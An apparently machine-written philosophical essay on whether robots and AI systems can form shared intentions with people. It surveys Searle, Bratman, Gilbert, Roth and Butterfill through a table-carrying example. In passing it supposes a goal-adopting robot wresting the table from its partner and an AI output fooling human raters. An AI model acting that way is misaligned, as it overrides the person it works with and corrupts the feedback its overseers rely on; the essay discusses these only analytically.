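# Can Machines Form Genuine Shared Intentions with Human Partners?

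## The question and the terms it needs

A shared intention is whatever makes it true that two or more agents intend to do something together, as when two people carrying a piano say "we're taking this upstairs" and both mean it. Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about what it consists of. Psychologists have looked for its beginnings in young children, and roboticists have applied the idea to machines that work alongside people. It is still disputed whether a machine could share an intention with a person, partly because much of the behavior that looks like intending together can occur without a shared intention.

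### One table, two doors

A person and a robot each take one end of a long table. The room has two doors, and only the person knows that the table has to go through the left one. The person says nothing, and they set off.

Robots already do roughly this kind of work. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that carries boxes, carts and stretchers with a person and uses the person's push to work out which way to go. Researchers have also run an experiment very close to the two-door example, with people at both ends. In *Estimating Human Intent for Physical Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (2017), twenty pairs carried a table with a small screen that only the leader could see, and only the leader received instructions about where to take it.

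As it walks, the robot is at least moving its end of the table without hitting anything. It gives way when the person pushes, keeps the table level and stops short of the door frame. It can do this without any idea of where the table is going, and a set of castors could do much of the same job.

The robot might also predict what the person will do. From their first steps and the first tug on the table, it estimates that they are heading left and starts to turn early. Castors can't do this, but prediction can serve any purpose. A robot ordered to keep the table in the room would need the same forecast to reach the left door first and block it.

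Suppose instead that the robot adopts the person's goal of getting the table through the left door. It now takes more of the weight when the person tires, and swings its end round when the angle is wrong. For many purposes, this help is all anyone wants from a robot. But the robot's goal is only that the table gets through the door. If the robot were strong enough, it could pull the table out of the person's hands, drag it through alone, and still achieve that goal.

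A shared intention to move the table rules that out. Each party intends that the two of them move it, relies on the other to do a share, and knows that the other does too. Their detailed plans must also fit together, since somebody has to walk backwards and they cannot both insist on going first. If the person puts down one end and leaves to answer the phone, a robot that only predicts the person's behavior revises its prediction, and a robot that has adopted the goal may try to finish the job. A partner in a shared intention has lost something it was relying on and may have grounds for complaint, though philosophers disagree about whether it does.

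On an uneventful trip through the left door, all four robots could make the same movements. Their differences appear when something goes wrong or one partner changes plans, which is why much of the useful evidence comes from interruptions, surprises and conflicts.

### The vocabulary

An intention is a plan that an agent has committed itself to carrying out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes it as "not merely predominant desire". The person with the table may want it in the left room and, for other reasons, also want it in the right one, but cannot sensibly intend to put it in both at once. Once the person settles on the left room, they plan further steps, such as propping the door open and turning the table on its side. Intentions can concern the future, as when the person decides at breakfast to move the table that afternoon, or they can guide an action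 already under way. The robot's case mostly involves the second kind, although a partner that could hold an intention only while its hands were on the table would be limited.

Joint action means two or more agents acting together towards one outcome, rather than side by side. Two removal workers who carry separate chairs through the same door, taking care not to bump into each other, act side by side. If they carry a sofa together, they act jointly. Psychologists often draw the line more loosely than philosophers do. *Joint Action*, a review by Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), cites a common definition that requires only that people interact socially and coordinate their movements in space and time to change something around them. So a robotics paper can report joint action between a person and a machine without reporting a shared intention.

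Joint attention is two agents attending to the same thing, each aware that they do so together. Vesper and colleagues give the example of a curious dog in the path of the sofa, where a glance between the carriers lets each find out whether the other has noticed it. If a robot and a person both notice the dog but exchange no such signal, neither can yet rely on the other to steer round it.

Partners can also communicate through the table itself. This is haptic communication, the exchange of information through felt force and motion, and it works in the dark or with a wardrobe blocking the view. The same push can move the table and show the other carrier where to go, so it is hard to tell whether a given push was a message or merely happened to be informative. *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023) studied pairs of people moving an object whose destination was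 uncertain, so that they had to reach agreement through force. It also criticizes much work on robots for giving the machine a subordinate role from the outset. The two-doors case does this too, because the robot has no view of its own about the doors and so has nothing to bargain over.

Goal inference means estimating a partner's goal from their actions. Suppose the robot initially considers the two doors equally likely, and a particular leftward tug is four times as likely from someone heading left as from someone heading right. After one such tug, the robot should estimate an 80% chance that its partner is heading for the left door. This calculation doesn't give the robot a preference about which door the table goes through.

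### Why carrying a table might bear on AI alignment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeats a common definition of AI alignment as the work of making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Because scientists still have little idea what goals or values today's leading systems have, if any, most research in practice deals only with behaviour. The word also has other uses, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who disagree about alignment often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as about the standard it should meet.

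The table is a small version of the problem. Only the person knows the goal, so the robot has to find out what would help while it is already moving. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this situation as a game, now called an assistance game, in which the person and the robot are both scored by the person's standard, which the robot does not know at first. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) argued that the everyday problem of robots misreading their users is coupled with the long-run problem of AI misreading human values, and predicted that better coordination with users would inform the general problem.

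Recent work also objects to how developers usually train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that get high ratings. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) contrasts this with assistance games, in which the person acts, the machine responds, and each can adjust to the other before the task is over. *AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes that such games should eventually replace training on human ratings for language models. It argues that a bad answer can fool a rater, whereas the assistant's score in the game depends on what the person really wanted.

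Joint tasks are also easy to test because the experimenter knows the correct answer, which is rare for questions about alignment. The experimenter picked the door, so they know whether the robot guessed right, and they can measure how long it took and how hard the person had to pull.

That convenience limits what the task can show. There are only two doors, and the person knows from the first step which one to use. People who ask a far more capable system for help with their health or their government may not know what they want, may disagree with one another, and could not list the possible goals. A robot that does well with the table has shown that it can find a goal somebody already has, but not that the same method works when the goal is vague or when the machine could gain by misreading it.

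### Three things "genuine" may mean

Suppose the robot gets the table smoothly through the left door, and someone asks whether it genuinely shared the intention. That person could mean any of three things.

On one reading, a genuine shared intention requires the robot to have the right mental states. It must be committed to the plan in whatever way people are, and it must have beliefs about its partner. Some would add that it must be conscious, so that there is something it is like for the robot to act with somebody. Carrying an object smoothly with a person does not show whether the robot meets this requirement, because the requirement is about the mental states behind the movement.

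Another is that something in the robot should play the right functional role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes one influential view on which a shared intention coordinates the partners' actions and plans, and frames their bargaining over how to carry it out. On this view, one can ask whether some part of a machine plays that role and leave consciousness aside. Computer scientists have taken this approach for decades. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specified commitment for artificial agents by stating the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. A robot designed along these lines would keep trying when the table jams in the doorway, and would stop when the table is through or when it finds that the table cannot fit. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, accept that even very advanced systems fall short of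 what people demand of a full partner, but deny that every interaction with a machine is therefore mere tool use. They credit some machines with a minimal kind of agency.

The remaining requirement is that the robot be answerable to its partner. If one of two friends carrying the table lets go without warning, the other can fairly say "you can't just drop it", and the first owes a reply. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the right to complain comes from a joint commitment, which can be as slight as one person asking "Want to?" and the other saying "Sure". When a robot lets go, its partner may shout at it, but the serious complaint seems to go to the manufacturer. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, a paper whose abstract is posted by CASSIS (2023), a research centre at the University of Bonn, argues that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable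 of comparable moral responsibility, and that current AI systems do not meet this condition. The requirement also applies in the other direction, though this gets less notice, so a person who walks off halfway to the door would have to owe the robot something.

These demands are separate. A removal worker who agrees to help while secretly planning to slip away has no intention of moving the table, yet is fully answerable for doing so. A robot might function just as a good partner does, even if nobody can say whether it has a mind and nobody is willing to hold it responsible. Arguing that machines can share intentions in the functional sense therefore doesn't address doubts about whether they can be answerable, and many disputes about "AI teammates" seem to involve this mismatch.

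### What the evidence can reach

Philosophers can define what would count as a shared intention and rule out machines that plainly lack a necessary part of it. They cannot determine by analysis alone what is happening inside a particular machine. Their conclusions are also only as reliable as the account of shared intention they start from, and these accounts conflict.

Experiments with young children are useful mainly as a check on those accounts. If small children act jointly before they can manage elaborate reasoning about what a partner believes they believe, then an account that requires such reasoning is too demanding for both children and robots. But robots don't warrant the same benefit of the doubt as children. When a toddler tries to bring back a partner who has stopped playing, it is reasonable to suppose that something like adult intention is developing, because the toddler is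 a young human being. A robot may make the same movement only because someone programmed it to look that way.

Studies of gaze and commitment between people and robots mostly measure the people. They can show whether a person follows a robot's glance, waits for it or feels bad about abandoning it. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) aim to help designers build robots that "exhibit and/or elicit" a sense of commitment. These are different, because a robot can elicit a feeling of obligation in its partner without being under any obligation itself. This evidence therefore bears on answerability as people experience it, but doesn't settle whether that experience is accurate.

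Force experiments come closest to the table example. Sensors in the handles record the forces between the partners, and researchers can use the record to work out who led, who yielded and how soon the follower caught on. This is good evidence about function, but two partners who each follow a private plan, and happen to be attached to the same object, can produce a record that looks cooperative. Trials with robots that carry things add a practical test of whether the robot reduces the person's effort, but a robot can pass it just by yielding and predicting well.

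Formal models have the opposite strengths. Their assumptions are all explicit, and researchers can use them to prove what an ideal partner would do with a given amount of information. But a "belief" in such a model is a set of probabilities, and calling it a belief is not evidence about minds. The models also can't explain how a machine comes to adopt a person's goal. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, for example, the robot is scored by the person's standard because that is one of the rules.

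Trials of AI teammates working with people on shared tasks yield scores, errors and ratings of trust. These results all concern function, and a high score may still come from prediction alone. Language-model agents, which are AI systems that run on a large language model and carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to judge because they talk. They learned from human writing, which is full of "we" and "I'll do my part", so such statements from them are weak evidence that they have committed to anything. Their behavior is better evidence, though it can also mislead. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents picked up one another's intermediate results from a common store, although nobody had told them that other agents existed. The study counts this as coordination but states that its measure does not establish that the agents intended to coordinate.

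## What philosophers require of a shared intention

People, too, can act in coordination without intending to. In 1990, the philosopher John Searle described people sitting in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each would have run there whether or not anyone else did. He then replaced them with dancers in an outdoor ballet whose choreography brings the whole company to the shelter at that moment. Although both groups may move in exactly the same way, only the dancers are doing something together.

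Searle concluded that the picnickers and the dancers differ in what they intend. Ludwig (2007) agrees in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, since the example holds everything else constant. Both a picnicker and a dancer intend "I am running to the shelter", but the dancer does so only because of another intention, roughly "we are performing this part of the piece". Much of the later debate is about what that other intention is.

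A few philosophers reject the starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe understand intention through intentional action rather than as a state of mind, so they need not look for an inner difference between the two scenes. People may also do things jointly that nobody intends, such as wrecking a local environment as a side effect of their separate projects, though it is doubtful whether that counts as acting together.

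One could also say that the dance company itself has the intention. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, distinguishes two versions of this idea. In the first, several people are subjects of a single mental state, much as siblings share a parent. In the second, the people form a group, which is a further subject and has the intention itself. Reductive accounts avoid both versions by explaining shared intention in terms of individuals' attitudes.

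Whichever account one accepts, the individuals need some commitment of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the case of a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds in order to win the space race. The student belongs to the country and does useful work for it, but does not care about the race. Partners in a joint action do have a commitment to it, and *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments* (Roth 2004) illustrates the difference with two examples. Suppose two people are going to Las Vegas by car and only one of them can drive. If the driver says "we're going to Vegas by car" and adds "but I won't do any driving", the driver's own plans are incoherent. An American can say "we intend to invade Canada, but I'll do my best to stop it" without incoherence, because the speaker is only dissenting from the country's plan.

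### Building "we" out of "I"

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988 that a we-intention, an individual's intention whose subject is "we", consists of ordinary intentions and beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their conditions are that a member of a group has a we-intention to do X if she intends to do her part in X, believes that the conditions for X's success obtain, and believes that the members of the group mutually believe this. A dancer would qualify if she intends to run on cue, believes the piece can succeed, and believes the rest of the company thinks so too.

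Searle replied with the example of a graduating class at a business school. Every graduate has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, according to which people benefit everybody by pursuing their selfish interests. Each intends to get rich and thereby do their part in helping humanity. Each believes that this will work and that the whole class believes it. The graduates seem to meet all of Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they then pursue their own careers, and it would be strange to describe them as acting together.

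Searle thought the graduates lack cooperation. Requiring each of them to intend to do a part in a *shared* activity would exclude them, but it uses the very notion that the account is meant to explain. Defining "part" without reference to sharing doesn't help either. If my part in our walk is just to go along at a certain pace, I can do it perfectly while tripping you up.

Some theorists hope to explain shared intention through team reasoning, in which each person asks "what would be best for us?" instead of "what would be best for me, given what the others do?" They would identify a shared intention by the reasoning that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether an intention formed this way commits anyone to the activity as a whole.

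The belief condition may exclude people who do act together. Ludwig imagines two criminals who have agreed that neither will confess. The police offer each of them immunity for betraying the other, and under questioning each comes to believe that the other will probably talk. Both stay silent anyway. In Ludwig's view, they have frustrated the investigation together by following their joint plan, although neither believed that the other was doing his part. One could reply that by then each man is just keeping a promise on his own. But the case at least shows that someone can stick to a joint plan without expecting it to succeed.

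### Searle's we-intention

Searle treats "we intend" as a basic kind of mental state, different from "I intend" and not built out of other states. Each participant has one. When a football player blocks an opponent "as part of our executing a pass play", the player's individual intention gets its purpose from the collective one.

Ludwig reports two constraints that Searle placed on any account of shared intention. There can be no group minds, since all consciousness is in individual heads, and what a person intends cannot depend on whether that person is right about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most people in the debate accept some version of both the claim that collective intentions are irreducible and the claim that individuals own them, and the challenge is to make the two compatible.

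The second constraint has the odd result that one person can have a complete we-intention alone. Suppose you see someone leaning on a stalled car and start to push, thinking "we are pushing the car". On Searle's view, your we-intention is complete even if the other person is only stretching their calves before a run, or if you are hallucinating and nobody is there. *Searle and Collective Intentionality* calls this position self-defeating as an account of social facts.

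A we-intention, in Searle's sense, is not enough for a shared intention. One person can have a we-intention alone, but a shared intention requires at least two people whose intentions fit together, and Searle says little about how they must fit. If your intention is "we will go to the beach this afternoon" and mine is "we will spend the afternoon in the library", we each have a we-intention, but we do not have a shared intention.

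Even perfectly matching intentions may not be enough for a shared intention. Ludwig describes inmates at three distant institutions for the criminally insane, each of whom dreams that an angel has recruited them, along with unnamed others, to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge. They escape and, by coincidence, plant explosives at different points on the bridge on the same day and set them off at about the same time. The combined explosions destroy the bridge, and each inmate thinks of this as something "we" are doing, but they do not intentionally do it together. If a real organizer had recruited the three separately, they would have intentionally destroyed the bridge together, even without meeting, because each could have thought of the others as the people the organizer had recruited.

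Ludwig also doubts that there is a special kind of intending. If you are pushing a car and somebody comes to help, you believe that you have company and intend to push the car *with* them, but there seems to be no reason for your mind to switch to a different type of state. Ludwig therefore places the difference in what people intend. Each member intends that the group do something because every member intends it, and that they do it according to one plan that they all have or will develop.

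The requirement that partners share one plan comes from a story about two house painters. Each prefers the same brand of paint and wrongly believes that the other insists on a rival brand, so each secretly refills the other's can with the brand they both like. Both intend that the two of them use that paint, and they do. But they had no shared plan to use it, because each relied on tricking the other.

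### Bratman's interlocking plans

*Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) describes two friends walking together down Fifth Avenue in New York while a man Bratman calls the Stranger happens to walk alongside at the same speed. The three avoid bumping into each other, and each does the best they can for their own purposes given what the others do, which game theorists would call an equilibrium. This is also common knowledge: each knows how things stand, knows that the others know, and so on. Equilibrium with common knowledge can't be what unites the friends, because they have it with the Stranger too. He expects all three to go on down the street, but he doesn't intend it, and for all anyone knows he would like to stop the friends but can't see how.

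Much of Bratman's argument relies on the difference between expecting and intending. Someone who intends to do something must plan further steps and rule out options that would get in the way, and shouldn't reconsider without a reason. Beliefs don't bring these demands. If I expect to offend somebody at tonight's party, I don't have to plan how to do it. A shared intention coordinates people's action and planning and structures their bargaining, so Bratman looks for a set of ordinary individual intentions that would do the same if people handled them rationally. For two people, the set is as follows.

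1. Each intends that the two of them do the thing: "I intend that we walk".
2. Each intends that they do it partly by way of the other's intention. Two mobsters might each say "we're going for a walk" while planning to drag the other along by a twisted arm. Both satisfy the first condition, but neither wants the other's intention to play any part.
3. Each intends that their subplans mesh, meaning that both people's detailed plans can be carried out together. I might want us to go to New York partly because you intend it too, and still plan to trick you onto the train when you mean to drive.
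4. Each is disposed to help the other to do their part, at least a little, if the other needs it.
5. Each person's intention lasts only as long as they know that the other's does.
6. Each responds to what the other intends and does, in a way that keeps the joint action on course. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond closely to each other, but there is no joint action that they are both steering towards.
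7. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Partners' plans can mesh in the required sense before they agree on every detail. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each intend that they paint a house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They don't need to have agreed on a colour yet, but each must intend that their plans will fit together, so that when they discover the clash they have a problem to settle, perhaps by bargaining. If both had happened to buy green paint and neither would have accepted another colour, their plans would fit only by luck. Partners can also have different reasons for acting together. Legislators from rival parties, for example, can pass a law together even when each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

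This construction is attractive because it adds so little to ordinary planning. If I intend that we get to New York by compatible plans, and you have settled on driving, then I act against my own intention if I buy two train tickets. I have to fit in with you because my plans must be consistent, as in any planning, and this plan includes you.

Critics have asked whether anyone can intend what *we* do. To intend something is to settle it, and if I settle whether we have dinner together, you seem to have no say. David Velleman, who raised this difficulty, answered it with intentions that depend on each other, such as "I will if you will". But two such conditional intentions may settle nothing, since both people could stay at home and remain true to them. In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) also points out that the existing accounts, including Bratman's, give each person a separate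 intention and don't claim that several people can form and carry out a single one.

Bratman answers that I can intend something that isn't entirely up to me if I can predict the rest. I can intend to work on my tan this afternoon if I have good reason to expect sun. Similarly, I can intend that we have dinner if I can reasonably expect that you intend it too and that our intentions will keep each other going. Some readers wonder whether a person who treats a partner like the weather is really acting *with* them. Roth similarly complains that the conditional version makes two people going for a stroll sound as though they were negotiating an end to hostilities. Still, predicting that a friend will come to dinner doesn't make the friend's coming less voluntary, so the objection seems weaker against Bratman than against Velleman.

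Bratman's account also risks circularity, because "we walk together" might already mean that we share an intention. He avoids this by using the phrase in a neutral sense, in which you and the Stranger are also walking together. The other conditions then have to make the walk a shared one.

Bratman limits the account in two ways. First, it covers only small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so it applies to a duet but not to an orchestra with a conductor. This limit matters for any partner built to take orders. Second, Bratman offers the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a pair who fail one of them may still share an intention. In *Is collective intentionality really primitive?* (2007), a response to both Bratman and Searle, Elisabeth Pacherie welcomes Bratman's general approach but objects that it requires too much thinking from the participants.

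### Gilbert's joint commitment

When asked what he is doing this afternoon, Ben nods towards Celia and says "we're going shopping". He might well be irritated by the reply "I see, you intend to go shopping and Celia intends to go shopping". Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, takes this reaction seriously. She sets three tests that an account of shared intention must pass and argues that no arrangement of personal intentions passes them.

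Under the disjunction criterion, the most surprising of these, people can share an intention even when none of them personally intends to carry it out. Suppose Ned and Olive have planned to hike to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned privately decides to go only halfway, and puts off mentioning it. When Pam meets them and asks how far they are going, Olive says that their intention is to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, and would still be right if she too had secretly given up on reaching the top. Agreements also support the criterion. If Gina says "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and Harry says "Sure", they share an intention at once, although nothing in the exchange guarantees that Harry personally means to go.

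The other two criteria come from an example in which Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops along a dusty road. Queenie slows down, Rom says "Can you hurry up a bit?" and she says "Sorry!" Later she stops and announces that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't decide that on her own. According to the concurrence criterion, he is right, because all the parties must agree to change or cancel a shared intention, or to release one person from it, unless they have some special understanding. People can drop their own personal intentions at will, so Gilbert infers that a structure made only of personal intentions could never explain why Queenie needs Rom's agreement.

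Under the obligation criterion, each party owes it to the others to act as the shared intention requires. When Queenie says "Sorry!", she concedes that Rom was entitled to complain. Gilbert's explanation is that Rom already owns Queenie's walking, in a sense, so he can demand that she keep walking and rebuke her if she doesn't. He may have this standing and still be wrong to use it, for example if a harsh word would make Queenie seriously ill.

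According to Gilbert, people share an intention to do something if and only if they are jointly committed to intend to do it "as a body". To intend as a body is to act, as far as several people can, like a single agent with that intention. The commitment takes effect when each person has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. It is not a set of separate promises, conditional or unconditional.

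All three criteria then follow. The commitment can outlast the personal intentions, so Ned and Olive may still be committed to reaching the top even if neither personally intends to any longer. Since the parties made the commitment jointly, only all of them together can rescind it. And because they jointly imposed it on each member, each can call on any of the others to honour it.

Bratman rejects Gilbert's verdict on the hikers, writing that "once Ned has changed his mind they no longer have a shared intention". Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tried to resolve this disagreement by asking other people. They gave 92 participants, recruited online, one of three versions of the story and had them rate from 1 to 5 their agreement that Olive's statement to Pam was accurate. The average was 4.56 when both hikers still meant to reach the top and 2.43 when both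 had secretly given up. In the third version, Olive had set out alone, given up, and then come across Ned resting on the path, and the average was 2.86. Gilbert's view predicts that the statement should score about as high when both hikers had secretly given up as when both were still committed, and well above the version with no joint plan. A second experiment, which replaced "our intention is to hike" with "we will walk", gave averages of 4.50, 2.44 and 2.71.

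The results of a tennis scenario were more favorable to Gilbert's view. Roz and Dan have decided to play five sets, but during the second set each privately decides to stop when it ends. Participants rated Roz's remark that they were playing a five-set match at 3.47, compared with 3.88 when neither player had changed their mind, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, ratings of the players' commitment fell from 3.70 to 2.83. In every experiment, the secret change of mind had no significant effect on whether participants saw an obligation.

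These results count against Gilbert's view more than an ordinary opinion poll would, because Gilbert holds that the parties to a shared intention understand what it binds them to. But the results are not decisive. In the version where the hikers quit secretly, Olive knows she isn't going to the top, so some participants may have judged her more harshly for insincerity. Both hikers had also quit, so the experiments don't show what people would say when only one has, as Michael and Butterfill acknowledge.

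Bratman agrees that partners usually owe each other something, but thinks that this obligation comes from ordinary morality. People who act together tend to make promises, or deliberately lead each other to rely on them, and it is wrong to let someone down after doing that. Where morality creates no obligation, Bratman sees none, but he argues that the people may still be acting together. Two singers can enjoy a duet after each has reserved the right to stop at any time. If I threaten to blow up your house unless you play tennis with me, and you agree, you don't owe it to me to turn up. A pillager can't hold a fellow raider to account for slacking off in the search for loot.

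Gilbert has an answer to each. She says the singers have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations, which they wouldn't need if they had none. The tennis player and the raider do owe their partners something, but this obligation is not a moral requirement, and all things considered, perhaps they ought to ignore it. Reliance arises only after people share an intention, whereas Rom explains his complaint just by saying "we're on our way to the shops". Bratman suspects that some such claims are "bluff", a word he borrows from Bernard Williams. A disappointed partner may be justifiably surprised, but that doesn't mean that anyone has wronged them.

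Gilbert's replies are consistent, but they work only if there are non-moral obligations that hold despite threats and wicked aims, which Bratman doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that because Gilbert treats joint commitment as basic, it may redescribe the obligations instead of explaining them. And when two people exchange expressions of readiness, they already seem to be doing something together. On her account, that would require an earlier joint commitment.

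### Leaving, and acting on someone else's intention

Many philosophers resist the concurrence criterion even if they accept that partners are answerable to each other. People sometimes decide on their own to leave a joint activity, and this doesn't always seem wrong. Gilbert has two replies. First, Queenie can stop walking, but she can't make her stopping faultless by her own decision. Second, partners often have a background understanding. If Queenie had arranged with Rom beforehand that she could turn back whenever she felt like it, he would have agreed in advance.

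The second reply is hard to test, because one can suppose a background understanding wherever a departure seems acceptable. There is a little evidence on what people think. In a study by Gomez-Lavin and Rachar, which Michael and Butterfill describe, participants seemed to think that someone leaving a joint activity must tell their partner but needn't ask permission. Löhr later objected that participants were asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" ask permission, a difference in wording that might explain some of the result.

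Roth keeps Gilbert's idea that partners are answerable to each other but relaxes her rule about leaving. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes too fast for Sue to keep up, she can object in a way that a passer-by can't. A passer-by who criticized Jack might be told that it was none of their business, but Sue's objection is part of the walk, just as telling yourself "no, that piece goes over here" is part of doing a job. Roth calls what Jack owes Sue a contralateral commitment, meaning one that a participant has to another participant.

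Roth doesn't think familiar moral rules can account for this commitment. The best candidate is a principle that T. M. Scanlon devised to explain promises. Roughly, if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want the assurance, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. But friends who trust each other often neither want nor give assurance, and Jack is still committed to keeping pace with Sue.

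Consent doesn't always fix a problem in a shared activity either. Suppose two people are painting a house together, and one insists on leaving to buy special brushes. The other knows that the brushes are no good and the shop is shut, but says "fine, go" so that the first will find out. By Scanlon's principle, neither has broken an obligation. Yet their plans now conflict, and something has gone wrong with their joint painting despite the permission.

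Roth describes a range of possible rules for leaving a shared intention, from letting a participant quit on any change of mind to requiring everyone's consent, which is Gilbert's position. Roth favours something in between. A participant who has acquired a reason to withdraw or to change the plan may at least sometimes do so alone, even if the reason wouldn't excuse breaking a promise, but the others can challenge the decision. This view fits everyday cases better than either extreme, though it leaves much to judgment about which reasons are good enough.

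Roth holds that when people act together, each must be able to act on the other's intention in much the way that they act on their own. If Sue has decided to turn left at the bridge, Jack could act directly on her decision, without first adopting it as his own. Most theories of action assume that this is impossible. On those theories, you can take my intention into account when you form your own, but you can act directly only on yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Roth's mechanism to a command, up to a point. Either partner may be able to revise the plan for both, and the other should go along unless they think there has been a mistake.

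Bratman would instead explain the same turn at the bridge by saying that Jack intends that their plans mesh, learns of Sue's plan, and adjusts his own. The two descriptions predict much the same behaviour on most walks but differ over whether Sue's decision has any authority for Jack apart from his own intention to fit in with her.

### The accounts side by side

Tuomela and Miller's entries and Searle's concern the we-intention of one participant. The others concern what holds between partners.

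| Account | Mental states | Common knowledge | Commitment | Obligation | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuomela and Miller | Each intends to do their own part and believes that the conditions for success obtain | Each believes that the group mutually believes this | Each to their own part | None built in | No rule |
| Searle | A basic we-intention in the individual's head | Not needed; the partner may not even exist | Each to what "we" are doing | None built in | No rule |
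| Bratman | Each intends that they act, by way of both intentions and meshing subplans, and is disposed to help | Required in the standard construction | Each to the joint activity, through their own plans | Common, but moral in origin and not essential | Either can end it by a change of mind, though this may break a moral obligation |
| Gilbert | Each expresses readiness to be jointly committed; no matching personal intention needed | Required, of everyone's expressed readiness | One joint commitment, which the parties make together | Essential, owed to each partner, and not moral in kind | Needs everyone's agreement, unless they have a special understanding |
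| Roth | Each has an intention about the joint activity and can act directly on the other's | Plays no part in the argument for commitments between partners | Each to the activity, to themselves and to the other | Partners are answerable to each other, which Roth calls commitment rather than obligation | Sometimes possible alone, for a reason that the others may challenge |

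## Whether a machine could meet those requirements

A machine that fails some of Bratman's conditions might still act jointly with a person in a less demanding way. Philosophers have described several such ways, mostly with toddlers in mind.

### The trouble with toddlers

Very young children tidy up toys with an adult, or pull handles in sequence to make a puppet sing. Several psychologists think that acting together like this helps children learn what intentions and beliefs are. In *Joint Action and Development*, Butterfill (2012) argued that if the psychologists are right, these children can't be doing what Bratman describes. In Bratman's account, partners have intentions about each other's intentions, and a child who could form those would already understand much of what joint action is supposed to help them learn.

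Butterfill considers the simpler objection, that toddlers are too young to think about other people's intentions at all, weak because it depends on disputed evidence about when the ability appears. The circularity is a problem at any age if intentions about intentions are an advanced achievement. Butterfill argues that they are, because understanding an intention involves grasping how it constrains the rest of a plan. For example, to understand that someone intends both to visit an aunt and to buy shoes in the same evening, you need some grasp of why they can't spend all evening in the shop.

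Bratman's defenders can reply that his conditions are only sufficient, so toddlers may share intentions in another way. But any other way would still have to coordinate the partners' planning, since that is part of what a shared intention is for. Colleagues who always have lunch in the same place can coordinate just by naming a day. But when the aim or the partner is new, as when toddlers join in new games or play with new people, routine no longer helps, and each partner generally has to keep track of what the other plans to do.

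Three claims can't all be true: that joint action helps children to understand minds, that all joint action involves a shared intention, and that shared intentions coordinate plans. Butterfill rejects the second. On his view, Bratman's account describes one kind of joint action, and another kind involves no shared intention. This makes joint action easier for machines to achieve, but it doesn't make shared intention any easier.

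### Four easier standards

Suppose Amin and Bertram each want a barrel in a boat. In Butterfill's terms, they have a shared goal if four conditions hold. Each man's actions are directed to getting the barrel into the boat. Each can identify the other independently of the task. Each expects the other to act towards the goal, and each expects the barrel to end up in the boat as a common effect of their actions. These expectations needn't be beliefs. The kind that psychologists measure in infants by where they look is enough, if it also guides action sensibly.

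The robot carrying a table through the left door could plausibly meet all four conditions. It needs a destination, a way to track the person, a forecast of what the person will do, and a model in which the table moves because both of them lift. Butterfill adds that the arrangement works only in favourable circumstances. If Hendrik makes Arch tidy up the toys by threatening him, their actions are coordinated by Hendrik's control over Arch rather than by their expectations. Arch's case is unfavourable because Hendrik controls what he does. The same problem arises for a remote-controlled robot, but not for one that acts on its own forecast of its partner, even if somebody ordered it to help and it can't refuse.

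Butterfill (2016), in *Joint Action: A Minimalist Approach*, set out a standard for joint action that requires no mental states. Two friends might kill a deer together, one startling it while the other waits on its escape route. Two rivals might also kill a deer without either knowing the other is there. In both cases the hunters aim at the death of the same deer, but only the friends' actions have a collective goal, meaning an outcome to which the actions are directed together and not just individually. It is enough that the actions are coordinated as a means to that outcome. Swarming bees looking for a nest meet this standard, and so might a robot that only yields to a person's push, if its yielding is organized to get a table moved. Most robots that work in contact with people would then be capable of joint action, and we could infer nothing about their minds from calling what they do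 "joint".

Butterfill also gives a case in which collective goals aren't enough. Two strangers on a plane each want to block the aisle, and each stands where the other's bulk will help. Their positions are coordinated for that purpose, yet each treats the other as a large stationary object. To exclude such cases, Butterfill adds that each agent must intend that they do the thing together, and that this intention can be fulfilled only if their actions have the collective goal. Butterfill calls this the Flat Intention View because it doesn't require intentions about intentions. It still rules out Bratman's mobsters, since a man locked in the boot of a car isn't acting to get to New York. For a robot that met this standard, getting the table through the door alone would be a failure. An engineer could write that success condition into a robot today, although critics would deny that the result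 is an intention.

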